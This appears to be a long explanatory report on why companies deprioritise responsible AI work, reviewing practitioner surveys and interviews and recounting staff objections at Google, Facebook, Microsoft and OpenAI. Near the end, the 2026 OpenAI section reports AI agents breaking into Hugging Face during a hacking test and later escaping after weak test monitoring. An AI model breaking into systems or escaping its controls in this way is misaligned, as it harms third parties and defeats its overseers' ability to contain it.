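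Other practitioners described "ethical fatigue" to Malone-Gawu, and one was tired of bringing up fairness in meetings that always ended with performance targets and deadlines. Repeated dismissal, rather than pay, caused this fatigue, just as it made the engineer cynical after the flood-insurance project.

### A review of 161 studies

These interview studies are small, but many others have similar findings. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies of people who work on AI in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. Interviews were the most common method, used in 106 papers with an average of 27 participants. Surveys were used in 28 papers and workshops in 26, and some papers combined methods. Only two included controlled experiments.

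More than 120 of the 161 papers reported that companies often gave responsible AI (RAI) work a lower priority than other AI development. RAI teams were understaffed and had to work within timetables and budgets that product teams set. Managers often resisted when the work would cost money or delay a launch. The problem tended to be worse at start-ups, which were struggling to survive and usually had no dedicated RAI team.

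This is strong evidence that the complaint is widespread, but the number of papers does not show how many product teams behave this way. More interview studies do little to correct a bias they share, such as the self-selection of volunteers. Because the review includes so few experiments, it offers little direct evidence that changing incentives would change what companies release.

Deng and colleagues also found progress. In papers from before about 2022, many developers had not thought of fairness as relevant to their work, and those who tested for it often did so on their own initiative or after a public scandal. Papers from 2023 onwards more often describe dedicated RAI staff and regular procedures for fairness testing. Some companies now count good documentation of how a model performs towards employees' performance targets, which gives employees an incentive to produce it.

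Most of the evidence that awareness of AI ethics has grown compares different people in different years, so some of the change could come from who took part. A study by Vaast is more convincing because it followed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. The practitioners saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. Even as awareness and formal roles grow, companies can still prioritise product work over responsible AI, especially if they expand product development even faster.

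Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies of the kind they review. They therefore have some interest in presenting the industry's progress and their own field favourably, although they plainly report the low priority of responsible AI work. Their figures on where participants came from are inconsistent. In one passage, Americans took part in about 80% of the papers, but in another the figures are 38% for the United States and 14% for the United Kingdom. On either count, most of the research concerns American or British practitioners, and only nine papers included participants from Asia.

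The review also found little research on generative AI and calls for studies of frontier labs. Most of the papers concern older systems that make predictions or classify people and things, like the hiring tool. The findings may not hold at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, where staff may see safety as part of the company's purpose but also work under intense competition.

### Lack of knowledge as a rival explanation

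A team might neglect ethical problems because it doesn't know how to solve them, even if no incentives discourage it from trying. More than 120 papers in the review also reported that practitioners lacked the knowledge or training for responsible AI work, including some who were employed to do it.

In one study, participants tried to make a model fair by deleting sex from its data. This would not fix the hiring tool, which could still mark women down for gaps in their work history. In another study, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding what each one meant. A longer deadline alone would not have corrected either mistake.

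Given how many papers report each problem, at least 81 of the 161 must report both. Each problem can cause the other. A company that gives responsible AI a low priority is unlikely to pay for much training or leave time for it. Conversely, if nobody knows how to measure fairness, managers will find it hard to set a target for it, and work without a target tends to get lower priority.

Engineers sometimes lack an answer because nobody has settled the question. When the specialists Ali and colleagues interviewed recommended fairness tools, engineers asked what score they had to reach, such as 80% or 85%. Often neither the law nor research gave a clear answer. Training engineers to run a fairness test would not tell them how large a gap between men and women the company should accept.

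Specialists help to separate the effect of incentives from that of missing knowledge, because they often know things that product teams don't. The applied scientist with three months before a launch knew how to look for harms, and the company had procedures for handling them, but the launch was going ahead whatever the team found. More training for that scientist would have made little difference. By contrast, someone who deletes sex from the data and believes the model is now fair needs training, and would probably make the same mistake without a deadline.

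## Surveys of practitioners

Product teams may neglect ethical problems because they don't know what to do about them, or because they gain more by doing something else. Interviews show that both happen, but not how often. Smith and colleagues surveyed 303 people working in or around product management about obstacles to addressing these problems, and interviewed 25 product managers in the United States.

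### Unclear duties and missing rewards

The survey respondents ticked every challenge that they or their teams had faced in using generative AI responsibly. These were some of their answers.

| Challenge | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Lack of clarity about what responsibility looks like | 77% |
| Lack of resources or tools | 46% |
| Lack of training | 39% |
| Lack of incentives | 37% |
| Lack of trust in the AI tool or model | 27% |
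| Lack of support | 17% |

Confusion about what to do seems twice as common as a lack of incentives, but the incentives respondents reported lacking were rewards for responsible use. Engineers and managers can also have strong incentives to do something else. A product manager who has to launch by 30 September to meet a quarterly goal has a powerful incentive, and might not think of that pressure as a lack of incentives. Respondents rated business pressure as a challenge at an average of 3.65 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.92 for discomfort about speaking up and 2.59 for being seen as causing trouble.

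Commercial pressure can also create uncertainty about what responsible development requires, as the theory of decoupling would predict. If a company sets no limit on the gap between the scores its tool gives men and women, it never has to hold the tool back for exceeding one, and its product managers can truthfully say they don't know what is required.

The percentages are also less exact than they look. Some 27% of respondents ticked "None" and 77% lacked clarity, which adds up to 104%, so at least 12 people must have ticked both. The findings also apply more to people who work with AI than to people who build it. Only about half of the respondents called themselves product managers, and almost a quarter worked in product marketing. Many worked in manufacturing or retail, and people could qualify by using a chatbot in their everyday work.

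The interviews illustrate the confusion. One product manager, whom Smith and colleagues call Jae, said many people didn't know what to test or why. Another, Danny, was asked about his company's responsible AI principles and replied, "Let's Google." A third, who compared adopting the underlying models to spraying asbestos in everyone's attic, complained that the companies behind them disclose too little for anyone else to judge the models' biases.

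*An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (Murali Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) drew on seven interviews and a survey of 51 practitioners. It similarly found that ethical guidelines seldom became working procedures and that practitioners lacked frameworks for applying them. The researchers recruited partly through their own contacts, so their results add little evidence about how common the problem is.

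Several of the product managers told Smith and colleagues that the interview had made them realise they were missing something. We would expect a direct question to have this effect if ethical fading had occurred, but also if the managers had never learned about the issue. Danny sounds more like someone who had never learned about it.

### Guardrails and gatekeepers

Engineers and ethics specialists often regard the product manager as a gatekeeper, who uses their own judgement to decide whether to release a product. According to Smith and colleagues, product managers see themselves more as "guardrails", who keep a team within limits set by others. A product manager acting as a guardrail would hold back a hiring tool that broke a company rule. If she thought the tool was unfair but it broke no rule, she would refer the question to a more senior manager, whereas a gatekeeper could hold it back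 herself.

The product managers saw their role this way partly because they thought, especially in larger companies, that overseeing ethics was a job for specialists. They relied on other teams to tell them about ethical problems, and often passed the decisions to more senior staff. Some safeguards also needed money, staff and cooperation from other teams, which a product manager could not simply demand.

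This can leave nobody in charge. An engineer assumes the product manager will decide, the product manager assumes an executive will, and the executive may never hear about the problem. Smith and colleagues ask where such a chain ends. In this form of diffusion of responsibility, each person passes the decision up a hierarchy, whereas on the hiring team three engineers of similar rank shared it.

The engineers' view of product managers may still be accurate. A product manager can often turn down a three-week fix without asking anyone, but may need approval from above to accept it. The engineer would then see the product manager as a gatekeeper, while the product manager would feel unable to do anything else. Product managers are also more comfortable believing that they only apply the rules, particularly if a delay would count against them.

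The product managers interviewed may have been unusually interested in the subject. A large Californian technology company sent the invitation to its employees and partners, assuring them that it would not see the data, and some participants recommended others. If even they felt that ethical decisions belonged to someone else, their less interested colleagues probably do too.

### What goes with responsible practice

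Smith and colleagues also asked survey respondents about eight practices. Five of them take a lot of time or need support from across the company:

- taking training in responsible AI
- using methods that explain a model's output
- testing for fairness or bias
- auditing generative AI tools
- adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

One person can do the other three alone: considering data privacy, asking about the data or model, and making the use of AI more transparent.

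Respondents were more likely to report each of the eight practices if their organisation had committed leaders, responsible AI principles or formal policies. Clear incentives were positively associated with only six of the practices, most strongly with audits. The two exceptions were considering privacy and building or using transparency approaches.

The multitask model can explain this pattern. A product manager can read a supplier's privacy terms in an hour, so this work barely competes with shipping, and whether she does it depends mainly on how much she cares. An audit may take weeks of several people's time. In the model, k is close to zero for the privacy check and much higher for the audit. But the pattern could also arise because no individual can arrange an audit without the company's support, however well the company rewards it.

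Delaying a release is the decision that matters most for the hiring team, but it was not among the eight practices in Smith and colleagues' survey. The survey therefore cannot show how often product managers delay releases or what makes them more likely to, although Smith and colleagues name it as an example of an action that requires organisational incentives.

The most striking claim in the study is that some practices were up to fourteen times more likely under certain conditions. This comes from an odds ratio of 14.44 for adversarial testing in organisations with a formal responsible AI policy. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

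odds = p / (1 − p)

Suppose that 10% of people without a policy do adversarial testing. Their odds are 0.10 / 0.90, or about 0.111. Multiplying by 14.44 gives odds of about 1.60 for people with a policy. To turn these odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves:

p = 1.60 / (1 + 1.60) ≈ 0.62

About 62% of people with a policy would therefore do the testing, roughly six times the share among people without one. The same odds ratio would give a very different multiple if the share without a policy were higher or lower.

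| Share testing without a policy | Implied share testing with a policy | How many times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | 13 |
| 3% | 31% | 10 |
| 10% | 62% | 6 |
| 30% | 86% | 3 |

"Fourteen times more likely" therefore overstates the difference unless testing is very rare where there is no policy. Even a threefold difference would be large, but whether the policy causes the testing matters more.

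Smith and colleagues suggest that some companies may introduce a policy and adversarial testing together as part of one strategy, though their data cannot confirm this. For example, a bank that worries about its regulator might do both. In that case, a company that copied the bank's policy without sharing its worry might not do any testing.

Another possible explanation is that testers are more likely to know about the policy. Danny didn't know his company's principles until he searched for them, and might have said in a survey that it had none. A colleague who ran adversarial tests would probably have had to read the policy first. Even if every company had the same policy, testers would then report having one more often than other people.

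### Speaking up under pressure

In an earlier version of the study, respondents who said that their supervisor encouraged them to think about responsibility made more suggestions about using AI responsibly (a correlation of 0.46, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). They also felt more comfortable volunteering ideas (0.56).

People who felt more business pressure made slightly more suggestions, although the correlation of 0.11 was not statistically significant. This is evidence against the simplest account, that pressure silences people, but it doesn't rule out an effect. People who make many suggestions are more likely to be told there isn't time, so they may notice pressure that quieter colleagues never encounter. Pressure could also have most of its effect later, when a team decides whether to act on a suggestion.

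The relationship with supervisors could also run in either direction. An encouraging supervisor may lead people to speak up, or supervisors may encourage people who already have good ideas. Cheerful respondents may also rate both their supervisor and their own conduct highly. To separate these explanations, researchers could measure how often people make suggestions before and after they change supervisors.

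### When deadlines or investors come first

Some practitioners say that commercial priorities get in the way of ethics. For *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), Olson, Fischer and colleagues surveyed 217 software practitioners in August 2024 and January 2025. The survey covered software in general, not only AI. Of the 181 people who answered the question, 68 said their employer had asked them to contribute to software they considered unethical.

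Olson and colleagues asked respondents which of four factors mattered most when their employer developed new features. Of the 180 who answered, 103 chose high quality standards, 30 chose user satisfaction, 25 chose investors' expectations and 22 chose meeting release deadlines. They were then asked how this priority affected the way teams dealt with ethical issues. Fourteen of the 22 whose employer put deadlines first (64%) said it interfered, as did 14 of the 25 whose employer put investors first (56%).

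These groups are very small. If three of the 14 people in the deadline group had answered differently, the figure would have fallen from 64% to 50%. Standard 95% confidence intervals run from about 43% to 80% for deadlines and from 37% to 73% for investors. The printed test statistics do not help much because the same ones appear for two different questions, so at least one set is probably a mistake.

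The comparison with quality is also less informative than it seems, because Olson and colleagues gave safety and accessibility, which are both ethical matters, as examples of quality standards. A company that puts safety and accessibility first already gives weight to ethics, so its staff would naturally report less conflict.

Eight respondents said their companies encouraged teams to collect more data about users than they disclosed. Respondents also described two cases in which teams gave accessibility a lower priority to speed up development, and one in which a team overlooked it because of the budget. Engineers describe the same pressures in interviews. The survey respondents were paid to take part, so they did not all volunteer because they had a story to tell, and 88 of them said their employer's software had no ethical issues.

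The survey also gives a more hopeful picture of engineers' power. Among people who had noticed ethical issues at work, only about a quarter said they could rarely or never intervene. A similar share said that telling senior colleagues about the issues rarely or never influenced the product. But the survey defined ethical issues broadly, and correcting the colours on a screen for people with poor eyesight is much easier than persuading a payday lender to stop lending. The interviews by Widder and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on how much of the business a concern threatens, and a question about ethical issues in general mixes easy cases with hard ones.

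People who shared their views with senior colleagues more often also reported more often that doing so had changed the product (a correlation of about 0.59). Persistence may work, but people whose early suggestions changed nothing also have less reason to keep making them, which would produce the same correlation.

Women and Black respondents were more likely than men and white respondents to feel that their opinions on ethical issues were valued. This seems to conflict with the evidence that ethics specialists from marginalised groups run greater risks when they object. But the two largest groups in the sample were 62 white men from richer countries, mostly in Europe and North America, and 61 Black women from the global South, so the effects of race and gender are hard to separate from those of country and employer.

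### How often teams say they consider ethics

For *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI* (2025), Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer surveyed 414 people in 43 countries, 307 of whom had experience developing AI. They told potential participants that the survey was about AI practices and did not mention ethics, so people could not decide whether to take part based on that topic. This should reduce the self-selection that affects many interview studies.

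About 68% of those with development experience said they considered ethical principles in their work "always" or "often", and 12% said "rarely" or "never". These answers are hard to reconcile with the many studies in which practitioners report that companies give responsible AI a low priority, unless considering a principle is a much weaker commitment than giving it time or money.

Respondents' practices support this explanation. They most often chose technical measures, such as removing bias from data and monitoring how a system performed. Assessing a system's ethical and privacy impact was among the least common measures. Respondents also considered privacy more than any other principle. Baldwin and colleagues think this is probably because digital privacy is an older idea than other ethical concerns about computers. A company can also be fined for neglecting privacy, so incentives may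 have strengthened that concern.

Baldwin and colleagues surveyed about 60 managers on how effectively their companies had built ethical principles into their products. About 57% rated the result moderately or extremely effective, but they were partly judging their own work. When asked who was responsible for making sure that teams followed the principles, 64% chose the development team, 64% chose upper management, and only 43% chose the ethics committee. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and the overlap could lead each group to expect another to act.

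In a smaller group of 34 people who wrote requirements or managed products, 20 thought that ethical requirements improved projects, while ten thought they hindered them. The respondents may have been thinking of requirements that were easy to meet. The same person would probably answer differently about a requirement to encrypt customers' data than about one to delay a launch by three weeks. Alternatively, conflicts between ethics and project goals may be less common than interviews with people who have experienced them would suggest.

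### Growth and caution as company goals

Surveys can show that companies focused on growth also compromise on ethics, but experiments let researchers change the goal. UNSW Business School's *How organisational goals can undermine responsible AI implementation* describes four experiments by Sam Kirshner and Jessica Lawson with more than 400 people. Participants read scenarios in which a company had to trade off an AI system's performance against its fairness or its ability to explain its decisions.

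Kirshner and Lawson varied the company's goal. In one version, a digital marketing and retail firm was trying to become a leader and one of the largest firms in its field. In another, it wanted to maintain its position as a well-regarded firm. Psychologists call the first goal promotion-focused because it is about gaining something, and the second prevention-focused because it is about avoiding a loss.

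People who read about the growing firm were more likely to compromise on responsible AI, while those who read about the cautious firm were more willing to delay a system to deal with ethical problems, even under pressure from competitors. Neither firm's goal mentioned ethics, and no participant's pay depended on their answers.

The goal also changed what participants said they valued. Those who read about the growing firm thought it less important for the firm's AI to be inclusive and to avoid unfair discrimination. The multitask model would not predict this change, which is closer to moral disengagement or ethical fading. However, participants may have been rating what would matter to such a firm rather than to themselves.

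In the experiments, individuals responded to a few paragraphs about an imaginary company, although UNSW Business School often describes the results as if the researchers had observed organisations. Its account does not say whether any participants built AI, and it gives no figures for the size of the effects. The experiments are reasonable evidence that a growth goal can influence a judgement about fairness, but weak evidence of how much it influences a product team that has heard the same goal every week for two years.

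If the effect carries over, a company might protect fairness testing by changing how it describes success. It could give the hiring team a goal of launching without a discrimination complaint as well as a launch date. The two goals would still conflict nine days before release, and the company would have to decide which counted more in the team's reviews.

### Whether practitioners value different things

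Incentives can override practitioners' ethical values only if practitioners hold such values. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) tested whether those values match the public's by surveying 743 people chosen to represent the US population, 755 crowdworkers (people paid to do small online tasks) and 175 AI practitioners.

On average, the practitioners rated responsible AI values as less important than the representative sample did, and they prioritised different values. A more recent comparison by Selling and Strimling also found that AI developers' values and political outlook differed from the public's. A team that cares less than the public about explaining a model's decisions may neglect this work even without pressure from management.

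Women and Black respondents rated the values as more important than other groups did, so the gap may partly reflect the demographic makeup of the AI workforce. Suppose women rate fairness at 8 out of 10 and men at 7, whether or not they work in AI. A public that is half women would average 7.5, while a workforce that is one-fifth women would average 7.2. The workforce would rate fairness lower even though working in AI had not changed anyone's views or deterred people who cared about fairness.

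The difference could also arise because people with strong objections avoid the industry, or because working in it changes people's views. Another possibility is that practitioners rate explainability lower because they know from experience how much accuracy or time can be lost in making a complicated model explainable. Members of the public have no reason to think about this trade-off, and might change their ratings after hearing about it.

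Liberal respondents were more likely than others to prioritise fairness, but respondents who reported experiencing discrimination were not. A company should therefore be careful about assuming that an employee's own experience of unfair treatment predicts what they will notice or object to.

Practitioners can still have ethical concerns despite a gap between their average ratings and the public's. An engineer might rate fairness slightly lower than her neighbour does and still be troubled by a tool that gives mothers lower scores. But given this gap, a harmful product does not by itself show that incentives overrode the team's values. If the team never shared the public's priorities, changing its bonuses would not be enough to make it act on them.

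### Actual conduct and missing people

Jakesch and colleagues asked about values, which people can only report for themselves, whereas someone else can check their conduct. A product manager who says she tests for fairness may mean that her team compared results for men and women before every release, or only that somebody once raised the subject in a meeting. She may also exaggerate, because most people prefer to describe themselves as responsible. Researchers could compare her answer with the team's test records, but only with the company's permission, and the companies with the least to hide would probably be the most willing to give it.

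The engineers with the most at stake are hard to survey. Smith et al. and Olson et al. both used Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. Smith et al. paid respondents $4 for about 15 minutes. An engineer at a frontier lab with $200,000 in unvested shares has little reason to take a survey for that amount, and may have signed an agreement not to discuss the work. Olson et al. expected such agreements to be common and made most of their questions optional. This protected respondents, but it also allowed those with the most serious conflicts to skip those questions.

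Surveys of current staff also miss people who have left. Suppose that 40 of a company's 200 engineers have a serious ethical conflict during a year, and 20 of them resign over it. A survey of the remaining 180 would find 20 with a conflict, or 11%, instead of the true 20%. The company could conclude that its ethical climate was improving when the people who objected had left. Smith and colleagues partly allowed for this by accepting people who had left product management within the past six months.

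A survey that followed the same engineers from the day they joined would need to continue after they left. It could then show whether those who resigned had been more concerned from the start than those who stayed. Former employees would also have less to fear from answering honestly, unless they still held shares in the company or needed a reference from their old manager.

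## Cases in which staff objected to company decisions

Surveys of current employees miss people who left over a disagreement, but some of them have described their objections publicly. Outsiders can sometimes check these accounts against leaked emails, recordings of meetings and the company's reply. The best-known cases involve Google, Facebook, Microsoft and OpenAI.

### Google's paper on language models

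Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, co-led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020 she and several co-authors wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, later published as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They warned that the models use a lot of energy, pick up racist and sexist language from the internet, and produce such fluent text that readers may wrongly assume the model understands it. Google had a commercial interest in the subject because it was already using a language model, BERT, on almost every search in English.

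That November, managers in Google's research division told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. She asked who had objected and why, and said she would agree a date to leave if the company would not tell her. She also sent colleagues an email criticising Google's diversity efforts. Google replied that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, but Gebru says that Google fired her.

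Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that the paper was submitted for review a day before its deadline, when reviewers needed two weeks, and that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. More than 2,000 employees signed a letter of protest. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised that Timnit Gebru's departure had led some staff to question their place at Google, but the company kept to its account of events. In February 2021 it dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had led the team with Gebru, saying that she had taken confidential documents.

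A missed deadline would justify a longer review, but not necessarily a demand to withdraw the paper. Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had added an extra check for papers on sensitive topics, and that a manager had asked researchers to "strike a positive tone" in a different paper. This makes a commercial motive more plausible. However, Gebru had set conditions for staying and criticised the company in writing, and Google might have parted with her for those reasons alone.

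### Facebook's engagement target

In 2018 Facebook began ranking posts by a score for "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like counted for one point, an emoji reaction for five and a substantial comment for 30. Facebook said it wanted to show people more posts from friends and family. But angry posts attract many comments, and the company's own researchers found that the score rewarded outrage. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave The Wall Street Journal internal documents about the score in 2021.

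Facebook's data scientists proposed that the ranking stop favouring posts that people were likely to reshare in long chains. The chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, agreed for posts about health and civic matters. In April 2020 a manager recorded that Facebook wouldn't extend the change to other subjects "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI [meaningful social interactions] impact".

This is more direct evidence than most interviews provide, because the manager recorded the reason at the time. It also fits the multitask model, since Facebook could count interactions every day but had no equally simple measure of the harm that an angrier feed might do. Haugen told a Senate committee that at Facebook "the metrics make the decision", and that this was itself a decision. People can reject a safeguard without feeling responsible if they can attribute the decision to a score.

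Facebook did fully adopt a related safeguard. Staff had worried since 2017 about giving an angry-face reaction five times the weight of a like, and in September 2020 the company cut the reaction's weight to zero. The Washington Post reported that users then saw less misinformation and were just as active as before. The safeguard that Facebook limited, by contrast, might have reduced engagement.

Zuckerberg called it "deeply illogical" to claim that Facebook pushed angry content for profit, since advertisers don't want to appear beside it. The company had also expected the 2018 change to reduce the time people spent on the site. These are good arguments that Facebook didn't want its users to be angry, but they don't explain why a safeguard wasn't allowed to lower the score.

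### Teams that lost staff or computing power

Microsoft had an ethics and society team that helped product designers apply the company's principles for responsible AI. The team had about 30 people at its largest in 2020, but a reorganisation that October moved most of them elsewhere. In March 2023, the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had just laid off the team's last seven members as part of 10,000 job cuts.

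Platformer obtained a recording of a meeting held after the reorganisation. John Montgomery, a vice-president, told the team that senior executives were pressing hard to get OpenAI's models to customers "at a very high speed". An employee asked him to reconsider because of the harm that products could do to society. He said he probably wouldn't, because the pressures had not changed.

The team later warned that artists could lose work if an image generator for Microsoft's search engine, Bing, imitated their style, and suggested blocking the names of living artists. Former members said the company began testing the product in several countries without adopting their suggestions. Microsoft said it had changed the tool before launch to address the concerns, and had increased the number of people working on responsible AI in its product teams and central office.

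Both sides could be right, because a company can employ more responsible AI specialists overall and still lose the people best at turning principles into product changes. Headcounts don't show whether ethics lost influence at Microsoft. A researcher would need to know how often product teams followed specialists' advice before and after the cuts.

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It pledged to give the team, over four years, a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Computing power is a frontier lab's main expense, and any that the team used was unavailable for building and running products.

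Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune (2024) reported that Leike had long disagreed with the company's leaders over priorities and complained that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". A Lawfare commentary quotes him saying his team had been "struggling for compute". According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later found that the team received only about 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power, much less than a fifth.

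The size of the shortfall depends on whether the pledge meant a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023 or a fifth of its total as that grew. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units in July 2023 and 500 a year later. The team would be due 20 units, or 4% of the new total, under the first reading and 100 units under the second. If it received 1% of the new total, it would have five units, which is a quarter of the first amount and a twentieth of the second.

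The pledge also had no yearly schedule, so OpenAI could have answered any complaint by saying that most of the computing power would come later. On Meyer and Rowan's account, a goal this vague is useful to an organisation. Lawfare's commentator concluded that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously, but the company may have cared about the risk and still given products priority whenever computing power was scarce. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed with Leike that the company had much more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

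### Warnings and dismissals at OpenAI in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. During the test, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (The New York Times, 2026) describes emails that two employees had sent to top executives months earlier, warning that OpenAI did not monitor its newest models well enough during tests. Executives told them that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time.

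Of these cases, this one is most like the engineer's problem with the hiring tool, because OpenAI kept to a release date despite a specific warning. The two employees said OpenAI added no further controls afterwards. Other staff told the newspaper that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its head of information security, Dane Stuckey, made most everyday security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved. A spokesperson said that OpenAI took every safety concern seriously and had channels for reporting them, but that it needed to improve faster.

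Journalists looked for these emails because the models later escaped. A large company receives many warnings, and those that aren't followed by harm rarely make the news, so the executives' decision may look more careless now than it did at the time. It is also unclear whether the monitoring the two employees wanted would have stopped the attack.

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years and blamed the company's whole way of working in an article in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. Robinson wrote that he had helped to draft the Preparedness Framework, the company's main policy on severe risks, and The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) credits him with the safety reports for 12 launches. He therefore knew the formal procedures well, and he thought new rules would not be enough because the "culture is broken".

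Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes from the essay. Robinson argued that OpenAI's method of releasing products, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as the models become more capable. He wanted frontier labs to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

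In *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reported that Robinson described his colleagues as smart people who try to make good choices, but who were "so busy sprinting that we seldom had the chance to consider big changes". The multitask model would predict this, because launches took the hours that larger reforms needed. Robinson also said he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aeroplanes or nuclear reactors safe, so part of the problem may be missing knowledge. More time would not have given staff that experience, although a company with different priorities might have hired people who had it.

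He thought stronger incentives for safety would have to come partly from outside the company. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". Pusateri added that the company was strengthening security in its test environments and working more with outside evaluators.

Two days before the essay appeared, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it later named as Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) confirmed the departures and reported OpenAI's statement that its investigation had found that the three mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" and had broken the trust the company's work depends on.

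The three fired researchers alleged in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) that OpenAI's reasons were pretexts, and that it had punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this. Korbak had posted in September that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). The early reports said that the three had allegedly given information to an outside AI safety organisation, but did not name the organisation or say whether the information concerned a danger.

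Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule that OpenAI would have enforced less strictly against people who hadn't criticised it. The fairest test would compare their treatment with that of employees who shared similar information but had never complained about safety, and only OpenAI has the records to do this. Whatever OpenAI's motive, colleagues who believe the researchers' account have a new reason to keep quiet.

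### Project Maven and the August training pause

Staff or internal reviewers sometimes prevail. In 2017 Google began work on Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for war, and about a dozen resigned. Google said the system only flagged images for human review and was not for offensive use.

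Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff in June 2018 that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A week later, Google published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons. Internal emails reported by The Intercept show that the contract was worth about $15 million at first, and that Google's sales staff hoped it would grow to $250 million a year. Even the larger figure would have been less than 0.2% of the 2018 revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet. But the contract could have led to much larger military work, so the staff won something of value.

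The victory was temporary. Other companies took over the work on Maven, and in February 2025 Google removed the promise about weapons from its principles. A company can keep such a promise for years while it requires little sacrifice, then drop it when the market or political climate changes.

OpenAI's pause in August 2026 began with a formal review rather than a protest. Early that month, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. At that level, a model could plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-defended targets with little human direction. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during such a model's development as well as at its release.

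On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the models it was about to release. In this kind of training, a model tries things and receives rewards for good results. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) also confirmed that the company had paused some training. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reported that its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. At the end of September OpenAI cancelled the launch of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns.

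Voss (2026), in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines*, wrote that OpenAI paused training in August because researchers had rated Astra as Critical. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* said only that Astra "may meet" the threshold, and it named the attack on Hugging Face as a second reason to strengthen the company's safeguards. It is therefore unclear whether the risk assessment would have led OpenAI to pause training without the attack.

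### Comparing the outcomes

The cases differ in what it would have cost the company to agree and in who or what was pressing it to do so.

| Case | Likely cost of agreeing | Pressure to agree | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook: angry reactions | None, as it turned out | Staff research | Agreed, after three years |
| Facebook: reshared posts | Lower engagement score | Staff research | Agreed for some subjects |
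| Google: Project Maven | A small contract and perhaps later ones | Thousands of staff | Agreed |
| Google: language-model paper | Public criticism of its own technology | One team, then thousands of staff after Gebru left | Refused |
| Microsoft: ethics team | Salaries and perhaps slower launches | The team itself | Refused |
| OpenAI: Superalignment | Less computing power for products | A public pledge with no yearly schedule | Much less than a fifth, according to reports |
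| OpenAI: monitoring of tests | A possible delay | Two employees' emails | Refused |
| OpenAI: August training pause | At least two weeks of training | A written threshold and a public attack | Agreed |

Staff objections are clearly more likely to succeed when acting on them costs the company little, as Widder and colleagues found when they interviewed software engineers. But cost can't be the whole explanation, because pausing a frontier lab's training is expensive. The most useful comparison is between two decisions OpenAI made about the safety of its testing, only months apart, before and after the attack on Hugging Face. The company did not slow its tests when two employees objected by email, but it stopped some of its training for two weeks after the attack.

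The attack gave OpenAI's executives much better evidence that the danger was real, but it also exposed the company to lawsuits, regulators and angry customers. Executives who cared only about safety would have had a new reason to pause, but so would executives who cared only about the company, so we can't tell from the pause which kind OpenAI has. In either case, the managers of the engineer with the hiring tool may take the flaw seriously only after a rejected applicant sues.

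How many staff object, and when, also seems to matter. Google's staff protested about Maven while the company could still let the contract lapse quietly. Most of Gebru's supporters signed their letter after she had gone, when agreeing with them would have required Google to publicly reverse a decision about one employee. Rules may also help if they specify when the company must act, as OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold did but its pledge of computing power did not. Eight cases are too few to show how much each of at least four possible causes contributed.

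Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, compares Google, OpenAI, Meta (Facebook's parent company) and Microsoft, and proposes a name for what happens when staff lose. "Ethics suppression" occurs when a company has formal ethical oversight that has little practical effect on its decisions. Frimpong suggests five mechanisms:

- Reviewers lack the power to challenge or change a decision.
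- Faster development leaves less time for review.
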